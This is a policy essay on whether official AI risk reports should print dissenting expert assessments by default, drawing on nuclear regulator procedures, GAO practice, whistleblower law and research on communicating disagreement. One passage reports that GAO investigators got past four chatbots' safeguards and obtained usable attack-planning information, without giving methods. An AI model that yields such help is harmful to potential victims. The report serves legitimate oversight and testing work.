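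NASA's procedures don't help if people find them too much trouble to use. During a spacewalk in July 2013, water leaked into the astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet and began to cover his face, but he got back inside in time. The crew had found water in the same helmet a week earlier, and the ground team had blamed a leaky drink bag. Investigators found that flight controllers had been reluctant to open a formal report on the first leak because they thought the process took so much work. An AI agency with 30 staff and a month to test a model would have the same problem if its dissent procedure required a long dossier, so a single page should be enough to start a dissent.

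### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate procedures for objecting to a draft and for objecting to a decision.

The first is non-concurrence. Before the NRC issues an important document, such as a reactor safety evaluation, several employees have to sign off on it. An employee who disagrees can refuse and explain why on a form. Her supervisor adds comments, and the manager responsible for the document writes a reply and may change the text. The form then goes with the draft to the person who gives final approval, who can't sign without seeing the objection.

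The second is the differing professional opinion, which an employee can file after the agency has taken a position. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who didn't work on the decision, and the employee can suggest names for one seat. The panel interviews both sides and writes a report. The manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the NRC's top staff official. If the employee agrees, the NRC can publish the file after removing any sensitive information.

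Michael Peck used both procedures. He had been the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station on the Californian coast, after scientists found a new earthquake fault nearby. Peck thought the station no longer met the terms of its licence and should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment would survive the stronger shaking the fault could cause. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in July 2013. The NRC rejected the opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September. It accepted the owner's argument that the station could withstand the shaking, and Diablo Canyon stayed open.

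The file is useful because both sides had to be specific. They largely agreed about the geological fault but disagreed about which of the station's earthquake standards the new evidence had to meet, so the dispute was as much about the rules as about geology. A reader who knew only that an inspector wanted to close a nuclear power station would probably have imagined a more dramatic disagreement.

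But the procedure took 14 months, which would be far too slow for a report on AI. The Associated Press also obtained a copy of Peck's opinion and reported on it before the NRC released the file. And the manager who appoints the panel and rules on its report may run the office whose decision is in dispute, so an employee has some reason to doubt that the hearing will be fair. In 2016, seven NRC electrical engineers instead petitioned the agency as private citizens to make nuclear power stations fix a flaw in their electrical systems.

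Non-concurrence would suit AI reports better because it happens before publication and doesn't need a panel. If a CAISSI biologist disagreed with a chapter of the science council's report, she could fill in a form, the chapter's editor could answer it, and both the form and the answer could go to the co-chairs with the draft. This would take only days. But the NRC's form is mainly for the person who signs the document, so the council would need an extra rule to show it to readers.

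### Printing the other side's letter

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It sends a draft report to the organisations it has examined and normally gives them up to 30 days to comment. It then reprints their letters in the report, answers the main points, and makes changes where it agrees. An organisation can't delay the report by failing to reply.

GAO did this with four AI companies in a report released on 18 November 2026. Its investigators had secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to see whether they would help someone plan an attack. According to MeriTalk (2026), all four resisted somewhat, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

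Anthropic pointed out the limits of the tests. GAO agreed that they captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and should not be used to compare the chatbots. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers, and asked where the details in the plans had come from, since the investigators had also used other sources and their own experience. GAO referred to its description of its methods and stood by its finding that ChatGPT had eventually provided information that could be used in an attack.

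The exchange of letters helps readers judge how much the report proves. A handful of trials is enough to show that someone can get past a safeguard, since one success proves it, but too few to show how often this happens or which chatbot is safest. Without the letters, a hurried official might well have used the report to rank the companies. MeriTalk also reports that the detailed findings don't name individual chatbots, which makes the report harder to misuse this way but also makes it harder for a company to challenge a particular result.

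GAO's practice protects the organisations it examines, but a GAO analyst who disagreed with her colleagues wouldn't get a letter in the appendix. This practice would therefore work best between agencies. For instance, CAISI could send a draft assessment to the UK's institute, print the institute's reply and respond to it.

GAO also has to get the evidence, and the White House has refused to provide it before. In 2001 GAO asked who had met with Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which later won the 2005 case about advisory committees. Cheney refused to provide the names. GAO sued in 2002, a judge ruled that GAO's head had no standing to sue, and GAO didn't appeal. The Super Intelligence Force could resist an audit in much the same way.

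### Reporting straight to Congress

Some federal officials can send reports to Congress without clearance. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and represents taxpayers, must send Congress two reports a year. The law bars the head of the IRS, the Treasury Secretary and the White House budget office from reviewing or commenting on them in advance. The advocate regularly criticises the IRS in these reports.

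Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside their own departments, have a slightly weaker right. Their regular reports go to the head of the department, who must pass them to Congress within 30 days and can add comments but not change the text. The limit is seven days for an especially serious problem.

CAISSI has no comparable right. Members of Congress learned about the halt to its publications from newspapers, and Khanna had to write to the Commerce Secretary to ask about it. If the law required the centre to send each assessment to Congress and the White House on the same day, with a classified annex where necessary, its staff could work as closely with the president as he liked, but he couldn't be the only one to get their advice.

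The law can protect a report better than it protects the person who writes it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials who had sued. An inspector general who expects to be dismissed may choose a less politically sensitive subject for the next report.

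### Whistleblower law

The Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits agencies from punishing most federal employees, including those at CAISI, for disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include breaking the law, abusing authority, and creating a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Since 2012 the law has also protected employees who disclose censorship of research or technical information that would lead to harm of this kind.

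The Act wasn't designed for ordinary dissents. If an evaluator's managers hide a test showing that a model can shut down hospitals, she has a good claim to protection when she reports them. If they accept her results but disagree with her that a 45% success rate is too high, her case is much weaker, because the law generally doesn't treat disagreement with a lawful policy decision as a protected disclosure. Even if she wins and keeps her job, her objection doesn't go into the report.

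She might also wait a long time for a decision. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears many of these cases, had too few members to decide appeals, and thousands of cases piled up.

NSA staff follow separate rules because so much of what they know is secret. They can take an urgent concern about an intelligence activity to an inspector general, who may pass it to the Director of National Intelligence. The director is then supposed to send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director, Joseph Maguire, held it back on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it a few weeks late, after the inspector general revealed its existence. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super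 Intelligence Force, so an NSA analyst with a complaint about the force's report might have to rely on him to deliver it to Congress.

AI company employees don't help write official reports, but agencies depend on what they know. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a danger to the state's Attorney General or to federal authorities. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The company can't use a contract to stop them. That matters because, until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses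 it.

The California law doesn't protect everyone who might notice a problem. It probably doesn't cover a salesperson who hears that a customer has used a model to attack a bank. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it applies to workers in any role. But it protects people who report a breach of the law, so it may not protect an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous even though her company has followed every rule.

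## Should dissenting assessments be included by default?

Including dissenting assessments by default would normally put an objection in the report itself, which whistleblower law does not do. American intelligence estimates already work roughly this way. A similar rule for AI reports would have drawbacks, and some research on how people respond to expert disagreement is evidence against it.

### What one number can hide

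Suppose ten agencies estimate the chance that criminals will use a new AI model to cause a major blackout within a year. Nine put it at 1% and one puts it at 30%. A blackout would cost £10 billion, and the government could prevent it by spending £300 million on the power grid. Since £300 million is 3% of £10 billion, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of a blackout is above 3%.

The ten estimates can end up on either side of that line, depending on how the report's authors summarise them:

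| Summary of the ten estimates | Result | Above 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1% | No |
| Mean without the highest and lowest estimates | 1% | No |
| Geometric mean (the tenth root of all ten multiplied together) | 1.4% | No |
| Mean | 3.9% | Yes |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but no row contains enough information. The median would still be 1% if the tenth agency had chosen 90%, and the mean would still be 3.9% if all ten agencies had agreed on 3.9%.

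A minister who could see the estimates separately could judge how likely the lone agency is to be right. If she gives its estimate a weight of only 7%, and the majority's 93%, the combined figure reaches 3%. She might give it far more weight if it were the only agency that employed grid engineers, or none if it had misread its test logs. Authors who print only the median make that judgement for her without telling her.

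The choice of summary, such as the median or the mean, matters most for harms that are severe but unlikely. It matters less when the harm is likelier. If nine agencies had put the chance at 50% and one at 79%, the median would be 50% and the mean about 53%, and the government should spend the money either way.

Showing the spread of assessments also tells readers how much a result depends on who did the work. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, cites an experiment in which 29 teams of similarly qualified experts analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. A government that had hired only one of the nine would not have known that most of the other teams disagreed with it.

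Default inclusion would also make objections harder for drafters to ignore. A drafter can ignore a comment in the margin, but if readers will see the dissent beside her text, she has to correct the finding or explain why the objection is wrong, as the European agencies did in their joint document on bisphenol A.

### The sea-level dispute

The best-known argument that an official consensus hid a severe risk concerns the IPCC's 2007 report. Its summary for policymakers projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The models behind this range covered the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers and slow changes in the ice sheets. They left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start sliding into the sea much faster, which nobody could model well.

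Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the drive for agreement often leads scientists to set this kind of uncertainty aside. There were already signs that it mattered. In early 2002, a large section of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke up in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then sped up. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The IPCC's 2001 summary gave a figure for what that ice might contribute in later centuries, but the 2007 summary didn't mention it, according to the excerpts from the article in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*. The 2007 range for this century was also narrower than the 2001 range and had a lower upper limit, which made the future look more certain even though recent observations had made it less certain.

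The researchers compared this with ozone science before 1985. Almost all models of the ozone layer left out certain chemical reactions that most experts had dismissed as unimportant. A few scientists worried about these reactions, but official assessments generally played the problem down. Then observers reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and the reactions turned out to explain it.

Solomon, Alley and colleagues wrote in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the article was misleading, and pointed to sentences in the summary that warned about the ice sheets. Susan Solomon had co-chaired the part of the IPCC responsible for the 2007 projections. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that readers notice a number in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications around it. People were already quoting the 59-centimetre figure without those qualifications.

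Within three years, several other assessments had concluded that sea level rise could exceed one metre. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, listed four of them and six research papers that agreed. One of the blog's regular contributors had co-written two of the papers. The IPCC raised the top of its range to 98 centimetres in 2013. In 2021 it put the top slightly above a metre for very high emissions and said it couldn't rule out a rise of about two metres.

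The higher estimates don't prove that the search for consensus produced the low one. The IPCC could also have been waiting for better models, and its summary did contain a warning. But if Oppenheimer and colleagues are right about how people read tables, a dissenting scientist would have needed her own estimate in the summary, next to the official range.

Experts who disagree with a report may not ask to include a dissent, even when the rules allow it. Hulme notes that the IPCC's procedures allow formal minority reports on its summaries, but that participants rarely use them. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist who thought the sea-level projections too cautious, gave one possible reason why scientists hold back. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that West Antarctica's ice could disintegrate. Hansen recalled that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more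 authoritative, and he suspected that cautious scientists also found it easier to get research money. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that allowing dissent may not be enough, and that someone should ask each contributor directly whether they disagree.

### Objections to a default rule

A rule that gives every dissenter a page could create false balance, in which readers see one expert against another and assume the field is evenly split. Printing the number of experts on each side only partly solves this. The psychologist Derek Koehler told 393 people how many members of an expert panel took each side on various economic questions. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. They were worse at telling which questions the experts largely agreed on than those who saw only the counts.

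A report can reduce the problem by giving the majority's reasons more space than the dissenter's, though Koehler's result suggests some distortion would remain. Omitting the dissent also distorts the picture, because readers may assume that everyone agreed.

Interested parties could also manufacture dissent. Tobacco companies spent decades promoting doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, and a company that wanted to delay AI regulation could try the same through a friendly panel member. Including dissent only from the report's contributors would keep out most hired critics, and the publisher could disclose each dissenter's financial interests. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's scientific panel on AI to have a standing conflict-of-interest committee, with rules on when a member must withdraw.

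A consensus rule gives a compromised member more power than a rule that allows dissents, because the others may weaken the main text to get her agreement. If they can publish without it, they can keep the stronger version and leave her to defend her position in a separate dissent.

Delay is a fair worry, since an agency could use the procedure to hold up a report it disliked. Fixed deadlines would mostly prevent that. The publisher would print the report without any dissent that missed the deadline, and would print a dissent unanswered if the majority's reply was late. Negotiating a consensus is also slow. The IPCC typically takes five to seven years to produce a report, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

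Some dissents would rely on classified information, which reviewers could redact as they would elsewhere in the report. Publication is harder when the disagreement itself must stay secret, perhaps because disclosing it would reveal that one agency has a source inside a foreign laboratory. Such cases justify a narrow exception, but not a general power to leave dissents out.

A harder objection to answer is that leaders could simply pick the view they like. People do read disagreement selectively. In one experiment with 338 participants, reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccination more supportive and opponents more opposed. Politicians probably react in a similar way. But a leader who wants a different answer can usually find an adviser to supply it in private, whereas a printed dissent comes with a name and the majority's reply, so legislators can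 see which advice the leader rejected. That may help them hold her to account, but it may not stop her from choosing the view she prefers, as the Iraq estimate of 2002 showed.

Finally, some people think that scientists have authority only when they speak with one voice. The foreword to the IPCC's first report, in 1990, acknowledged a minority of opinions that the report hadn't been able to accommodate, but didn't describe them. It still presented the assessment as an authoritative statement of the international scientific community's views. Hulme sets out the opposite argument, that including credible minority views can add to a body's authority by showing that its procedure was fair. He notes that people accept court rulings that aren't unanimous. But judges, unlike scientific panels, have the power to make the losing side obey.

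### How readers respond to disagreement

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Each experiment compared a message about science that expressed some kind of uncertainty with one that didn't. By the reviewers' count, telling people that experts or studies disagreed never had a positive effect, and it had a negative one in 17 of the 48 publications. Numerical ranges and probabilities never had a negative effect. (The review's own table seems to include an exception to each claim. In a 2006 study, disagreement improved readers' view of the state of scientific knowledge, and in one from 1995, numerical uncertainty made the source seem less expert.)

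This evidence against printing dissents is weaker than it looks, because the "negative" effects include readers feeling less certain or thinking scientists were less certain. Those were the only negative effects in the table for seven of the 17 publications, and readers should come away less certain if experts really do disagree. The other ten are more worrying, because people also lost trust in the source, lost belief in the message, or became less willing to act on it.

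Telling readers about disagreement or other uncertainty usually has little effect. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested how 2,247 Americans responded to disagreement and three other kinds of uncertainty. Most had no significant effect on belief, credibility or behaviour. Only disagreement had negative effects, which were occasional and slight.

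*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles. It reports effects as *d*, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small. Disagreement made attitudes towards the message less favourable by only 0.12, and it didn't significantly change how credible people found the message. Contrary to the earlier review, ranges and probabilities also worsened attitudes slightly, by 0.15, but that figure comes from just three studies.

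How a report words its uncertainty may matter more. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment text, one group read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were out of work. A second group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while a third read that the figure was uncertain and could be "somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, the vague sentence had a large negative effect on trust in the number (*d* = 0.75), while the numerical range had no significant effect.

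Participants in that experiment read about uncertainty in a single estimate, not a dispute between two agencies, but the result is still a reason to avoid phrases such as "some experts disagree". A reader who learns that one agency puts a risk at 2% and another at 25% at least knows how far apart the agencies are.

Readers also need to know who is dissenting. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) ran three small experiments with 320 people in total. Each participant read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and a critic called it debatable. Participants trusted the scientist more, and were more inclined to believe the claim, when the critic worked in a different field. Only the student sample took much notice when the critic had a vested interest, such as working for a maker of weight-loss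 pills. Printing a dissenter's expertise should therefore help readers, but printing her financial interests may not be enough. This supports Tucker and colleagues' case for a committee that can exclude her.

Hiding disagreement also carries a risk. In two experiments with a total of 3,331 people, researchers told participants that different shares of experts, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, supported an environmental policy. Greater agreement increased support for the policy among people who already trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, possibly because near-unanimity made them suspect collusion.

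None of these experiments tested how officials respond to a government report that includes a reasoned dissent. Most participants were students or members of the public who read a short message once, whereas a minister can ask her staff to explain a disagreement. The results are therefore more relevant to the public summary of an AI report than to the version that officials use.

### Does dissent improve a group's decisions?

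Dissent can be useful before publication because it may improve the discussion. Psychologists have tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member of a group gets only part of the information. The best option looks mediocre to everyone until they pool what they know.

In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to make a hiring decision of this kind, with four candidates. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did significantly better, even when nobody initially favoured the right candidate, and did better still when somebody did. The researchers attributed this mainly to more intensive discussion.

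In an earlier experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues compared groups that really disagreed with groups that had a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the preferred option. Real disagreement did more to stop the groups from looking only for information that supported what they already thought. An AI panel therefore probably shouldn't appoint an official dissenter or treat a report without dissents as a failure.

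One dissenter may also make it easier for others to speak. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, people often went along with a unanimous group that gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. When one other person gave the right answer, people went along with the group only about a quarter as often.

Asch's participants and the small groups in the other experiments had no careers or budgets at stake. They also disagreed while the decision was still open, whereas a printed dissent appears after the decision is made. A default rule would bring the same benefit only if it encouraged people to object during drafting. It could discourage such objections if an agency saved its best argument for its printed dissent and stopped trying to persuade its colleagues. To prevent that, the rule could require dissenters to raise an objection with the drafters before publishing it.

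### Four possible rules

The ten agencies that disagreed about blackouts could be working under any of four rules:

| Rule | What the minister would read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus only | "The agencies consider the risk low" | The authors may settle on vague wording or leave out the 30% |
| Dissent at the chair's discretion | The same sentence, or both views, depending on the chair | A chair who disagrees with the dissenter can leave her out |
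| Dissent on request | "One agency disagreed", if that agency asked for a note | A nervous official may not ask, and the note may give no reasons |
| Dissent by default, with listed exceptions | 1% from nine agencies and 30% from a named agency, with reasons from both sides | It takes more work and may give a weak dissent too much prominence |

Consensus is a reasonable choice for a report when its main task is to establish what nearly everyone accepts. A new panel may also need to show governments that its members can agree on something. But consensus is poorly suited to a report that has to inform an urgent decision about a severe risk, because ministers may need to act before the experts agree.

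If the chair decides which dissents to include, a good chair can filter out trivial objections. But the chair has often approved the disputed text, and a dissenter shouldn't have to rely on the chair's fairness. A right to dissent on request removes that problem. This right can itself be a minimal form of inclusion by default, as in the 2024 rules for the *International AI Safety Report*. The fuller version in the last row also requires the publisher to ask contributors whether they disagree and to print their reasons.

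The closest published proposals for AI are for the UN panel. Morse and colleagues wanted footnotes for governments and wanted the experts to include every credible position, partly to show readers how uncertain the science is. Tucker and colleagues also want competing views in the text. Neither proposal would give an expert or a testing agency the right to print a dissent over colleagues' objections.

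Pouget and colleagues suggest separate reports instead. Governments and scientists would write a broad UN assessment together over several years, while independent scientists would write a yearly one on advanced AI. In 2007, Oppenheimer and colleagues similarly suggested short reports on particular climate change risks, perhaps by competing teams of experts. Separate teams don't have to agree on wording, so they may disagree more openly. But Pouget and colleagues also suggest that the two AI reports could share experts and staff, which would make agreement between them less informative.

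Hulme describes an argument that the IPCC, which assesses climate research, should encourage minority reports instead of just permitting them. That is close to including dissent by default, since the IPCC would have to seek out disagreement.

### What a default rule could contain

A workable rule for AI reports would have to settle several details in advance, because people are more likely to agree on a fair procedure before they know who will be in the minority. One version could be:

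| Detail | Provision |
|---|---|
| Who may dissent | Any agency or expert who contributed to the report, and any agency that the mandate entitles to see the draft |
| Subject | A finding, a method, a confidence level or an important omission |
| Timing | The secretariat asks every contributor when it circulates the near-final draft; dissenters have five working days, and must already have raised the point unless the draft has changed |
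| Length | One page for each disputed finding; people who share an objection write one page together |
| Evidence | The dissenter identifies the disputed text, gives an alternative and explains the reasons; other contributors must be able to inspect the evidence, in secret if necessary |
| Attribution | The name of the agency or expert, with relevant expertise and financial interests; an individual may stay anonymous if she faces a real risk of retaliation |
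| Majority's reply | Up to two pages, within five working days, including how many contributors support the finding |
| Exceptions | Secret or dangerous details, legal restrictions, personal abuse, repetition of another dissent, and objections unrelated to the report |
| Classified annex | The full dissent goes here if reviewers remove anything from the public version, which marks each deletion and gives the reason |
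| Summary | A sentence on any dissent from a main finding, next to that finding and with the dissenter's number or confidence level |

The evidence requirement has to be modest. A dissenter who had to prove her case could object only when the majority was obviously wrong. Someone who thinks a test was too short, for instance, may have no results of her own, but she should still have to explain what a longer test might find.

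An independent referee should apply the exceptions, because an author who is tired of hearing dissent will see almost any of it as repetition. An inspector general or a retired judge with a security clearance could decide within two days. The publisher should then disclose how many dissents the referee excluded and on which grounds, unless this would reveal a secret.

It is harder to decide whether individual employees should be able to dissent. If every analyst could publish a dissent, agencies might become less willing to lend staff to joint reports. But if only agencies could dissent, an agency head could silence the only person who understood a test. As a compromise, employees could send written objections to whoever signs the report, as they do at the US nuclear regulator, and the referee could decide whether readers need to see them.

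Contributors could also file too many dissents. If 40 panel members each wrote a page on each of 20 findings, the dissents would fill 800 pages, more than most readers would finish. Joint pages should keep the number down, and so should attribution, since few experts will want to sign a minor objection.

### Two agencies and one model

In a hypothetical case, two agencies write a joint report for a head of government about a model that can break into hospital networks. They have compared their logs and agree that the model succeeds in 45% of attempts on a simulated network. They also agree on the event they are judging, a criminal group using the model to shut down a hospital within a year.

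The lead agency puts the chance at 2%. It expects hospital staff to notice failed attempts and the developer to cut off the attacker's account. The other agency puts the chance at 25% because it believes many small hospitals have nobody watching their networks at night.

If the agencies had to agree on one text, an editor could truthfully write that both consider such an attack unlikely, but this would hide the fact that their figures differ more than twelvefold. Under the default rule, the secretariat asks the second agency whether it disputes anything in the near-final draft, and the agency sends a page within five days. The lead agency replies that its figure already allows for small hospitals, since criminals usually prefer larger victims who can pay more.

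The second agency's page names a group of hospitals that failed its checks, which would be useful to an attacker. A reviewer moves the name to the classified annex and marks the deletion. The summary then needs only three sentences:

> The two agencies agree on what this model can do. The lead agency estimates a 2% chance that criminals will use it to shut down a hospital within a year. The second agency estimates 25%, because it doubts that small hospitals would notice failed attempts.

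When two agencies disagree, neither is a majority, so the lead agency's view shouldn't get more space just because that agency wrote the draft. Readers might still have good reason to trust one agency more. If the second agency regularly inspects hospitals and the lead agency doesn't, the report should include that fact.

The head of government can now test the disagreement by asking inspectors to stage harmless break-in attempts at 50 small hospitals and count how many hospitals notice. Before the inspectors start, the second agency commits to lowering its estimate below 5% if at least 40 notice, and the lead agency commits to raising its own above 10% if fewer than 20 notice. In the meantime, she can ask the developer to watch for attacks on hospitals, which is cheap enough to be worthwhile whether the lead agency's 2% or the second agency's 25% is right.
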